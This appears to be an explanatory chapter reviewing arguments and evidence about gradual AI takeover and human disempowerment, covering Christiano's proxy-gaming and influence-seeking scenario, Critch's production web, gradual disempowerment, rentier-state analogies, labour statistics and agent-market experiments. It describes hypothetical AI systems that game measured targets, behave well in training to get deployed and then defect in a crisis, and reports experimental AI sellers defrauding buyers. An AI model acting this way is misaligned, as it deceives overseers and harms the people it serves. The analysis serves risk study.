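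In a 2019 essay, Paul Christiano, whose recent takeover forecasts appear in the previous section, explained how the proxies used as targets could drift away from what people value. In a 2021 essay, Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described automated firms that trade mainly with one another and use up resources people need. Christiano's argument depends on bad targets and Critch's mostly on competition, so a reader can accept one and reject the other.

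### Raising what people can measure

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects AI to widen an existing gap between how well people can pursue goals they can measure quickly and goals they can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote has no quick way to tell whether the help was any good. Trial and error works for goals that people can measure within a short time, and machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale. Christiano therefore expects that AI will make it much easier to reduce reported crime, for example, but won't make it as much easier to prevent crime.

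At first the proxies work reasonably well. A company that pursues profit mostly does so by selling things people want, and a police force that tries to reduce complaints mostly does so by treating people better. As the AI systems improve, they find easier ways to improve the measured results. The company manipulates its customers and captures its regulator. The police suppress complaints and hide their failures, so residents feel safer than they are. Legislators pass laws that appear to address real problems and justify them with increasingly convincing stories.

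People notice some of this and respond by choosing better measures or banning particular tricks. Christiano thinks this works for a while, but that the economy eventually becomes too complicated for people to work out the corrections themselves. They then ask AI systems to do it, but those systems also need a measurable target, so the same problem recurs. By then, millions of systems pursue simple goals that a large reform would disrupt, and together they work against it. A country that slows down on its own falls behind economically and militarily.

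Everyone may never agree at any one moment that something has gone wrong, because people really do get richer for some time and the early signs look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Christiano's essay calls the result "going out with a whimper". The loss it describes is that human reasoning no longer affects where society is going, which need not involve mass death at this point.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that hard-to-measure goals will stay hard to measure. AI could interview every patient of a hospital at length about whether treatment had improved their lives, which no hospital could afford to do with human interviewers. Christiano's point about corrections still applies, since the interviewing system might learn to elicit happy answers. But people could check a sample of the interviews, and if those checks remain reliable, no further layer of correction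 is needed.

### A firm that games its score

Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This doesn't tell us how much damage to expect. A small model, invented for illustration and not taken from Christiano's essay, can show what the damage depends on.

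A firm receives a score of u + g, where u is useful work and g is gaming, meaning anything that raises the score without helping anyone. Its effort is limited by the budget

u²/2 + g²/(2k) = 1/2

where k is its skill at gaming. The squares mean that each further unit of either activity costs more than the last, and a higher k makes gaming cheaper. To get the highest score, the firm shifts effort between the two until one more unit of each costs the same. One more unit of useful work costs u and one more unit of gaming costs g/k, so g = ku. Putting this into the budget gives

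u = 1/√(1 + k)  and  u + g = √(1 + k)

| Skill at gaming (k) | Useful work | Gaming | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cannot game) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 3.00 |

At k = 8, the score has tripled while useful work has fallen to a third. Someone who saw only the score would conclude that the firm was doing better than ever.

In the same model, the gain from a correction can disappear as the firm becomes more skilled. Suppose an auditor halves the reward for gaming, so the score is u + g/2. When the firm's skill k is 8, useful work rises from 0.33 to 0.58. If skill then rises to 32 and the audit stays the same, useful work falls back to 0.33.

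The model so far assumes that AI improves only gaming. If AI also improves useful work, the first term of the budget becomes u²/(2a), where a is skill at useful work, and without an audit the firm chooses u = a/√(a + k). If a rises from 1 to 4 while k rises from 8 to 32, useful work doubles from 0.33 to 0.67, although gaming still makes up eight ninths of the score. In this version, useful work falls only if skill at gaming grows more than twice as fast, in percentage terms, as skill at useful work. Christiano's conclusion therefore depends on AI improving gaming much faster than useful work, which he claims but does not demonstrate.

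### Influence-seeking systems and correlated failure

In the second part of the essay, some AI systems no longer pursue even the proxy and instead try to expand their own influence, as corrupt bureaucracies and growth-obsessed companies do. Like the misaligned system in the previous section, they would behave well in training and testing because doing so gets them deployed.

Christiano writes that he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. They could be common because power helps with so many goals. But he also suggests that, because developers improve AI gradually, a system might learn roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough for seeking influence to improve its performance in training. Influence-seeking may also be spread across an economy of interacting systems rather than come from a single one.

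In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking AI systems mostly behave well while people could still recover from their misbehaviour. Then a crisis, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, causes a few automated systems to fail. Their failure creates conditions that other systems never encountered in training, so more of them fail, and people panic and make it worse. Once recovery is impossible, the influence-seeking systems have nothing to gain from continued cooperation. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure, or "going out with a bang". He also mentions a quieter version in which military leaders give an order one day and nothing happens.

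Small failures might give little warning of this. If companies fix each one quickly, society may never see a medium-sized failure that would lead it to depend less on machines.

AI systems can also fail together without seeking any influence. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* describes how a single unusual input can trigger the same error in every agent built on similar models. Because no agent disagrees or raises an alarm, the error looks confirmed to the people monitoring them. This supports Christiano's claim that automated failures can be correlated, but it isn't evidence about the systems' motives. Such failures would also be simpler to fix than influence-seeking, since operators could use models that differ from one another.

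In the essay, Christiano assumes that society deploys AI broadly before things go wrong, and he notes that this becomes less likely the faster AI improves. If AI research accelerates as he now expects, the slower economic failure he described is less probable than it looked in 2019, and the same problems would more likely appear first inside an AI company.

### Firms that trade mainly with one another

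The main story in Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* is about what Critch calls the production web. "Multipolar" means that there are many powerful actors instead of one.

The story begins with software that helps managers run companies. It works so well that managers can leave almost everything to it, and companies that refuse to use it start losing to those that do. The most automated companies negotiate and deliver fastest, so they prefer to deal with one another. Soon this group includes automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build nearly anything, so it no longer needs anything from companies outside it.

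People benefit from cheap goods, and the workers whom the firms replace receive generous retirement packages. Each firm's real objective is encoded in a huge network of numbers that training adjusted to produce successful business decisions, though it could loosely be described as maximizing production. Even the firms' boards can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity", and regulators can't follow the transactions. Competition law offers little help because courts ask whether consumers are better off, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods.

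By the time people agree that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, the firms are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The firms gradually exhaust or destroy farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

Critch tells four versions of the story, all of which end with people unable to survive. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. In the fastest version, which takes little more than a year, autonomous organisations make deals in a digital currency.

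Critch argues that competitive pressure drives the result no matter who carries out each step. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives even if the people at the front change or someone briefly wanders off. On this view, making one company's AI safe, or shutting that company down, changes little because a competitor takes its place. Critch wants individual systems to be safer, but argues that somebody must also reduce the pressure to compete.

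The four versions are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem, since the same person chose every ending. They show that the order of events need not matter, but not that real competition is strong enough to overcome every obstacle. In many industries it isn't. Electricity networks and water companies, which a production web would need as suppliers, are often local monopolies under close public supervision.

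### When nobody in particular is responsible

Two years later, Critch returned to the production web in *TASRA* (2023), written with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The paper classifies large-scale harms from AI by accountability, based on whether a unified group created the technology, whether the group expected a large effect, whether it expected harm, and whether it intended harm.

| Type of risk | How the harm arises | Example |
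|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Many creators contribute and none is mainly accountable | The production web |
| Bigger than expected | The creators expect no major effect on society | A free advice chatbot leads whole groups of friends to quit their jobs |
| Worse than expected | The creators expect a large benefit and cause harm by mistake | An email assistant teaches people to distrust one another |
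| Wilful indifference | The creators accept harm as a side effect of profit or influence | A company ignores signs that its product creates problems for users |
| Criminal weaponisation | Criminals intend harm | Terrorism |
| State weaponisation | A state uses AI as a weapon | War |

The closest real case of diffuse responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by more than a trillion dollars within minutes. People then stepped in and reversed the damage. The crash shows that automated systems can together do something none of their owners intended. But it was a sudden malfunction that everyone could see, whereas the production web would be gradual and, for years, profitable.

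Critch and Russell also show how a proxy can fail. They imagine an email assistant that suggests replies and explains to the user why each one is wise. It gets positive feedback whenever a user sends its suggestion. Nervous users accept more suggestions, so the assistant learns to point out how a friend might take offence. After some years, many people have become anxious and secretive. The company only wanted to sell a useful product, but it measured how much people used the assistant, not how they felt about their email.

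In a companion story, governments use software to mediate their negotiations, and its developers treat frequent use as a sign of good performance. The software settles small disputes to everyone's satisfaction while making agreements so complicated that officials can no longer manage without it. Trade declines and wars become more frequent. Both stories are fictional, but a company could test for the problem they describe by asking its users whether they are better off.

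Critch and Russell reduce the production web story to four steps. AI spreads while it is useful, competition leads institutions to hand over control, people fail to agree on when to slow down, and the finished web has no commercial reason to protect them. They propose that companies report their use of computing and communications, much as they already report their use of money, and that an institution monitor the combined reports. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly recommends mapping how agents interact, because a harm that arises between several agents may not be traceable to any one of them.

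The classification separates diffuse responsibility from wilful indifference too sharply. In the production web scenario, the boards know fairly early that they no longer understand their own companies, but they carry on. A court might reasonably call that indifference. Holding such boards liable would then be a remedy, which is easy to overlook when the scenario is labelled as one where "nobody is responsible".

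### When the machine sector outgrows the human one

A production web would show up in economic statistics as a sector in which machines make things for other machines. Fast growth in that sector would not by itself harm anyone.

Suppose that the machine-to-machine sector accounts for 1% of output and grows by 20% a year, while the other 99% serves people and grows by 2%. The two are equal in size when

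0.01 × 1.20^t = 0.99 × 1.02^t

This gives t = ln 99 / ln(1.20/1.02), or about 28 years. By then the machine sector has grown about 173-fold and makes up half the economy, but output for people has also grown, by about 75%. If the population stays the same and people share that output as they do now, everyone is much better off than at the start.

The shift would hurt people only if both sectors needed the same resource and its supply failed to keep up with demand. Suppose the machine sector starts with 1% of the electricity and its use grows in proportion to its output. After 28 years, the machine sector and the human-serving sector would each need about 1.7 times today's entire supply. Neither would run short if power companies could build enough capacity for both.

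If people and an AI-run machine sector compete for scarce land, water or power, prices rise and the resources go to whoever pays more. People who own part of the sector, through shares, pensions or taxes, can spend its income on what they need. People who own none of it, and whose labour no longer gives them much bargaining power, could be outbid. They would then depend on a government to reserve land, water and power for them. A falling human share in the sector's ownership, and food or energy prices that rise faster than ordinary incomes, are therefore better warning signs than the sector's share of output.

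Critch and Tsimerman fill in these missing conditions in a later version of the story. Robots gain legal rights, earn their own money, and eventually outnumber people as both consumers and voters. Solar panels become more profitable than crops on more and more farmland. People protest but have no economic or political power, and most of those who remain starve within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture. This version is more complete than the 2021 original, but it also depends on more things going wrong, because legislatures would have to grant robots the right to own property and vote, and could refuse.

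### Customers, owners and laws

A company that makes nothing people want normally goes out of business, but companies in a production web can survive by selling to each other. A mine sells ore to a steelmaker, which sells steel to a robot factory, which sells robots to the mine. Economists would class most of this as investment. Real economies also invest a great deal, but their investment normally leads to something people consume, and here it never does. Human shareholders normally want to spend their returns eventually, so a closed loop can last only if its owners cannot get at the profits or are not people.

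Ownership is therefore a serious obstacle for the scenario. If every firm's AI system did what its shareholders wanted, an automated firm could make all the same trades and still pay dividends. Christiano replies that shareholders will own increasingly valuable companies on paper while their AI advisers manipulate them into believing that their money has an effect. This may happen, but the systems would then be misaligned with their owners, so competition alone would not explain the outcome. A better answer is the pollution and other costs to outsiders in Critch's story, since a firm that obeys its owners perfectly can still ruin a river if they live elsewhere.

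Governments exist partly to prevent that, using laws, taxes and police. Critch and Russell answer that people built the fossil fuel and tobacco industries and then found them very hard to regulate, because the companies interfered with the regulators. An AI industry could act faster. But many governments did eventually restrict smoking, so the comparison also suggests that regulation can work. Critch's scenario is more convincing for the air than for the land, because a country can forbid anyone to cover its own farmland with machinery without other countries' agreement, but it can't protect the atmosphere alone.

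A government with an obedient army could also cut off a factory's power. In one version of Critch's story, though, governments find no way to close the production web without a civil war against the firms and the people who depend on them. Christiano made a similar point on the podcast AXRP (2021), where he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. By then people would have no alternative to the system, and it could stop them from dismantling it. Nearly everyone doing anything in the world, most of them AI workers, would also oppose dismantling it. This explains why a late shutdown might fail, but not why governments would wait that long, particularly if people still ran the army and the power stations.

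Finally, markets have always relied on imperfect proxies. Long before AI, firms chased profit and officials manipulated statistics, yet living standards rose enormously. Much of this gaming failed because it required many people and one of them exposed it, or because a competitor offered something better. An AI system might not need accomplices, but auditors and journalists can use AI too, and in the model of the firm, an audit works as long as it improves along with the gaming.

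Nobody can settle by argument alone which side will improve faster. One test would be to compare firms' own performance figures with the findings of independent inspectors over several years. If the gap between them grew most in the firms that relied most on AI, that would be good evidence for Christiano. If the gap didn't grow, the case for treating profit as a newly dangerous target would be weak.

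### More code, but no more use

Researchers can already study the gap between activity and results in software, because programmers leave records of nearly everything they do. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Microsoft's internal records showed when many of them started using AI tools. The researchers matched each of these developers with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

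With all the tools combined, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits (saved bundles of related changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the release figure excludes any effect of the most autonomous agents, which by design cannot release software directly.

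The researchers also studied new software in four large online stores. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 by April 2026. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the stores. More of the apps had hardly any users. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

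A manager who paid programmers by the commit would badly overestimate what AI had done for customers. The study shows a proxy diverging from the result it is meant to track, but it doesn't show anyone gaming the proxy. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap in releases mainly to work that people still do, such as reviewing and testing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that extra code can replace very little of the human work at the next stage. The flat use of new apps may reflect poor quality, or users may not have time to find and try so many. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and they do not cover software that companies write for their own use.

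Demirer and colleagues cite research by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. Readers still gained something, because many minor titles each found a small audience. A large number of mediocre products can leave customers better off if they can ignore the ones they don't want.

The human bottleneck in software is also relevant to the production web. People who review code now keep automated production from running far ahead of human judgement, but they also slow their companies down. Newer AI tools already take on later stages of the work, and the researchers expect this to narrow the gap between coding and releases. A company that let AI approve AI-written code would release software sooner than competitors that kept human reviewers. Critch describes this kind of pressure, though here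 faster releases could equally mean more good software.

### Markets of AI agents

Since 2025, economists and computer scientists have been studying economies in which AI agents buy, sell and negotiate. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a chapter for a handbook of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, examines what institutions such markets would need. It identifies the difficulty Christiano raised, that nobody can be sure what the agents are optimising.

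*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which assistants shop for consumers and other agents represent businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result for consumers when search worked perfectly, but performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a fast response was worth 10 to 30 times as much as better quality. Businesses in such a market would do better to spend money on speed than on quality, and customers would get worse products even though every agent was trying to serve its client.

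*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports widespread fraud in experiments where AI agents traded credence goods, such as car repairs. The seller of such goods knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. When agents met repeatedly, the sellers soon learned to lower their prices, and the buyers came back. The buyers judged offers mostly by price, so the sellers got away with the fraud. Sales were concentrated among fewer sellers than in comparable experiments with people. Making the sellers care about others reduced their dishonesty but did not improve how they set prices.

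These results are the closest experimental parallel to Christiano's worry, because the buyers relied on a visible number and the sellers satisfied it at the buyers' expense. They come from a simplified market and one model, GPT-5.1, which newer systems have surpassed. Human mechanics also cheat, and real customers have reviews, second opinions and courts.

AI agents also do badly in the double auction, one of the simplest markets economists study, in which buyers and sellers both announce prices. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that markets of AI agents settled on the competitive price less reliably than markets of people. This counts against both essays' assumption that automated firms will be formidably efficient. It is also a reason to worry about handing markets to AI agents now, since even an economy with the right targets works badly if prices don't reflect what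 things cost and what people will pay.

Other experiments have no human customers. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents had limited resources and needed energy to keep running. Without explicit economic instructions, they produced things of value, exchanged resources and temporarily supported one another. Trade was an obvious way to cope with the scarcity and energy needs that the experimenters had built into the environment, but the results still make it harder to argue that machines would never trade among themselves without people telling them to.

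*Agentic Web* (2025) describes a self-sustaining loop of this kind, in which agents produce data sets and software tools for other agents instead of people. It presents the loop as a source of efficiency, while calling for rules that can keep up with it. Whether the loop helps anyone depends on how it is connected to the rest of the economy, a property that Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call permeability in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge without anyone planning it. In a permeable economy, both gains and crashes can spread easily from agents to people. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want people to design agent markets deliberately, for example by using auctions to share out resources fairly and by directing agents towards goals people have chosen together. Somebody would still have to decide how to measure progress towards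 those goals.

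## How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if every AI agent did what its owner asked and no system ever sought power for itself. In its account, governments, markets and media serve people as well as they do partly because they need people's participation, and AI could remove that need.

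Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because people put pressure on them. Voters dismiss governments, customers switch brands and workers strike. Governments and companies also depend on people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it benefits from keeping people healthy and educated even when no election is near. A company needs staff, and customers with money to spend. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it, but Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more than votes and boycotts.

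If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the dependence on people ends. Deliberate influence weakens too, since a strike achieves little against a company that can run without the strikers. This can happen without the bad proxies described in the previous section. Even if AI systems carry out their instructions faithfully, other people may lose out because those giving the instructions have less reason to consider them.

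| Domain | What people supply now | What could replace it | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour, and spending paid for by wages | AI workers, and purchases by firms and AI systems | Strikes, choice of employer, buying power |
| Culture | Creators, audiences and followers | AI that writes, selects and reads | The power to let a harmful idea die out |
| State | Taxes, soldiers, police and officials | Taxes on AI profits, automated forces and offices | Bargaining over taxes, refusal of orders, revolt |

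### The economy

Workers' pay has made up about 60% of US output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People therefore produce most of what the economy makes and buy most of it, mainly with money they earn by working. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. AI could compete for nearly all mental work, including the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move to.

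Employers have ordinary reasons to replace workers with AI. They can copy an AI system in moments, while a person takes years to train, and they pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. Expecting automation can also speed it up. A student who expects AI to do legal work may not study law, and a firm that expects to automate a department may stop training people for it. Skilled people then become scarcer, which gives the firm another reason to automate.

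Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In a hypothetical economy that produces 100 units, workers receive 60 and have no other income. Output then triples to 300 while labour's share falls to 10%, so the workers receive 30. A transfer of another 30 units, a tenth of output, would restore their old income. They would be as well off as before but would direct 20% of the economy's spending instead of 60%, which is relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if they can no longer afford necessities, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

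Wages may even rise at first. In a simplified model in the paper, based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages are therefore poor evidence against the scenario, which makes it harder to test.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" for beliefs, customs and values as well as art and media, and they describe it in evolutionary terms. Ideas compete for followers, and the ones that spread best survive, whether or not they are good for anyone. But ideas have always needed living people to hold them and pass them on. A community that adopted a ruinous belief tended to lose out to other communities, and the belief declined with it. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such a belief in circulation however much it harmed its human followers.

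The paper gives one early example of AI models picking up and preserving a cultural pattern. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes displayed a volatile and manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. The harm was small. People did most of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating, so the episode is still far from a culture that can do without people.

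Human culture might also flourish while mattering less. The paper compares this with Indigenous cultures in North America, which have gained new ways to make and share traditional art but remain marginal within modern states.

The argument is harder to assess for culture than for the economy, because culture shapes what people want. If people in 2060 prefer AI companions and AI-written novels, they would be getting what they chose, though an observer today may find that sad. To call it disempowerment, one would have to show that they could no longer change course if they wanted to.

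### The state

Rulers have long had to bargain with the people who paid their taxes and fought their wars. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, attribute much of the growth of public schooling and political rights to this bargain. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. Automated surveillance and weapons would let a government rule with the consent of fewer people, and could help it stop a protest before it grew.

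The legal system could become harder to influence as well. If officials ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and how to interpret existing ones, legislation may become so complicated that citizens can't challenge it without AI of their own. Elections would continue, crime might fall, and public services might improve. Nobody would have to plan this loss of influence, unlike a scenario in which a ruler deliberately uses automated forces to seize power.

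### Why each step looks reasonable

A hospital manager who lets AI schedule operations may shorten the waiting list. A minister who automates tax inspections may catch more fraud, and voters will probably approve. If either kept the work in human hands, they would give up a real benefit and barely affect how much influence people have overall. Anyone who refuses to automate may also fall behind a competitor or a rival state. Pollution works in much the same way, since each car trip is useful and does almost no damage alone.

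The three domains can correct one another, as when a government regulates an industry or a public campaign changes a law. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread damage. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend its money on influencing laws and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did, and each success brings in more money for lobbying.

Policies meant to protect people in one area can also reduce their influence in another. Taxing automated firms to pay everyone an income would prevent poverty, but citizens who used to finance the government would then depend on it. Restricting AI-made media would give the government power over what people read before they vote. Giving voters more direct power over the state would make the state more vulnerable to whatever influences the voters.

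These side effects depend on how governments design the repairs. Ministers would have much less leverage over people whose income came from an independent fund that only a constitutional amendment could change than over people whose benefits they could cut in the annual budget. Kulveit and colleagues show that a repair can backfire, but not that every version of it must.

### States that live on oil

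Some governments already depend little on their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live on rents, usually from oil. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, uses them as a model of an automated economy. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with abundant natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine attribute this largely to incentives. A government funded by natural resources gains little from building schools, and citizens who contribute no money have little bargaining power. If AI becomes the main source of wealth, they argue, governments and companies will have the same reason to neglect people.

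States that depend on resource revenue have a mixed record of providing for their citizens. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource rents of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people still live in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers in such states decide how much to spend on welfare based on what threatens their hold on power. If so, automating the police and the army would endanger citizens more than automating offices, because it would remove the threat that makes rulers generous.

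Financial incentives alone do not explain why oil-rich governments neglect their citizens. Suppose a government takes 40% of whatever its citizens earn. A dollar of school spending that raises lifetime earnings by $3 eventually returns $1.20 to the treasury, however much oil the country has. If competition from AI cuts the gain in earnings to 50 cents, the treasury gets back only 20 cents. Full automation might even make education worthless. The financial argument that AI would lead governments to neglect their citizens therefore holds only if human work loses most of its value. A large, heavily taxed AI industry would not be enough.

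Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per inhabitant in a national fund. It had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found the oil. Drago and Laine also cite research in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. That is encouraging for the United States and Europe, which already have democratic institutions. Drago and Laine reply that AI would be a stronger curse than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, but AI and robots could replace those people too. An oil state also has a long-term reason to diversify because its oil will run out, while the supply of AI and robots would not.

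Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. A rising corporate share would be ambiguous, though, because it could also mean that governments had succeeded in taxing AI profits to support their citizens.

### Losing control when nobody gains it

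*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, whereas stories about AI often treat it as something that passes from people to machines. Under the paper's definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens anyway, or a lottery win, which depends on chance. The definition covers people's ability to get what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, as well as their ability to direct AI systems.

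On this account, control requires four things. People must be able to set and change their goals. They need a working way to observe what is happening, decide what to do and act. They need enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The people and systems they rely on must also work towards compatible goals. AI can undermine any of these without acquiring goals or power.

Chin and colleagues give academic publishing as one example. AI has made low-quality research papers very easy to produce, while checking a paper still takes an expert's time. A large open-access archive responded by accepting survey articles in computer science only after they had passed peer review elsewhere. Its moderators had lost some of their ability to decide what was worth publishing, although no AI system had gained that ability.

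Several groups can lose control at once. Three companies supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses bought in 2025, according to a market estimate in the paper by Chin and colleagues, so a fault at one supplier could disable services for thousands of customers at the same time. For humanity as a whole, the paper describes the danger as an accumulation of local decisions to delegate, many of them sensible. This supports Kulveit's account of the mechanism.

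The definition covers many ordinary setbacks, and the paper acknowledges that such losses of control have long existed, so counting them would reveal little about catastrophe. The paper's distinction between levels of control is more useful. A shepherd who relies on a dog still controls the flock without directing each sheep. Gradual disempowerment would be a loss of control at the higher level, where people notice bad results and set new goals.

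### What the 2026 labour data show

The first economic step would be employers needing fewer people, and researchers can look for signs of this in payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, covering millions of workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap for young workers has widened steadily since they first reported it in August 2025.

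The 19% is a relative figure, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. If both groups started at 100 and the less exposed occupations stayed there, the exposed group would fall to 81. If the less exposed occupations grew to 125, the exposed group would also grow slightly, to about 101. Firms can also produce such a gap by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone.

The cause is disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates when the study's first version appeared, although the study tried to control for other economic shocks. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. Those findings make a fluke in the ADP data less likely, but the date fits both interest rates and AI as explanations.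 Interest rates rose sharply during 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November.

Several prominent studies compare employment trends with how much each occupation uses or could use AI, according to a Brookings review of the field. These comparisons cannot rule out another cause that affects the same occupations, such as high interest rates. The evidence that AI is responsible would be more convincing if the gap between occupations more and less exposed to AI persisted after interest rates fell, or if firms that adopted AI cut their hiring of beginners more than similar firms that did not adopt it.

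Even if AI caused the whole gap, these data would show only a shortfall for one age group in some occupations, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of output falling towards zero. More worryingly, firms that hire few beginners now may have few experienced employees in fifteen years and then find automation hard to avoid. This would be an example of the paper's prediction that employers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. The absence of a gap among experienced workers fits that prediction, but also fits the simpler explanation that current AI can do beginners' tasks and little else.

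Payroll data also don't show who makes decisions. Kulveit and colleagues propose other measures, such as AI's share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and the share of popular media created by people. A lasting rise in AI's role on these measures would be better evidence for the scenario than a weak job market, provided the change also became harder for people to reverse.

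### Conflict and backlash

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out the people who would object. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he examines the scenarios of Kulveit and Kasirzadeh and argues that they contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss of influence makes the next more likely. Real societies also have balancing feedback, which slows a process down. He thinks it comes mainly from organised resistance, political conflict and differences between countries.

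Textile workers in England destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects more such conflict because AI now threatens skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers. He also expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies to defend those companies. Europe, China and the United States have different labour protections and technology regulations, so he doubts that the same process would unfold everywhere.

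If enough people believe that AI will make them powerless, they may restrict it before it does, and the prediction would then prove false. Jedlička calls the point at which such anticipation redirects AI development a "social singularity".

Companies sometimes go back to hiring people without pressure from a political movement. Chin and colleagues describe how the payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents, and slowed its hiring. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company started recruiting people again. But this correction happened because the AI was worse than the people it replaced. As AI improves, bad service will less often give companies a reason to keep people, and the pressure to do so will have to come from other sources.

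Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about collective action. But his claim that their account contains only reinforcing feedback is too strong. They discuss regulation, redistribution and stronger democracy as possible corrections, then explain how these might fail. His historical cases are also better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. He acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that governments may suppress an uprising and entrench the existing order, and that some paths could still end in disempowerment.

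Differences between countries also offer only partial protection. Kulveit and colleagues fear that countries that limit AI would fall behind economically, leaving the most power with the states whose people have the least influence. Much therefore depends on timing, because strikes and refusals to obey orders are most effective while employers and governments still need people. A backlash in the next few years would be more likely to succeed than one after most work and policing had been automated.

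### Ownership and redistribution

Income from shares, pensions or public payments could replace lost wages, as it could for people who own part of the machine sector in the previous section. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this income might keep people comfortable, but doubt that it would preserve their influence.

Their paper cites Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not preserve power during rapid growth. His historical example is the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment, because many landowners stayed comfortable long after losing political dominance. They also owned mostly land, while someone with a broad share fund would own part of the new industries.

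Ownership also has to be enforceable. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz consider a future in which people become too weak to defend their property rights. Shares are worth little if a government can confiscate them, or if their owners can't understand or overrule the managers. Public payments are vulnerable too, since whoever controls the army and the courts can stop them.

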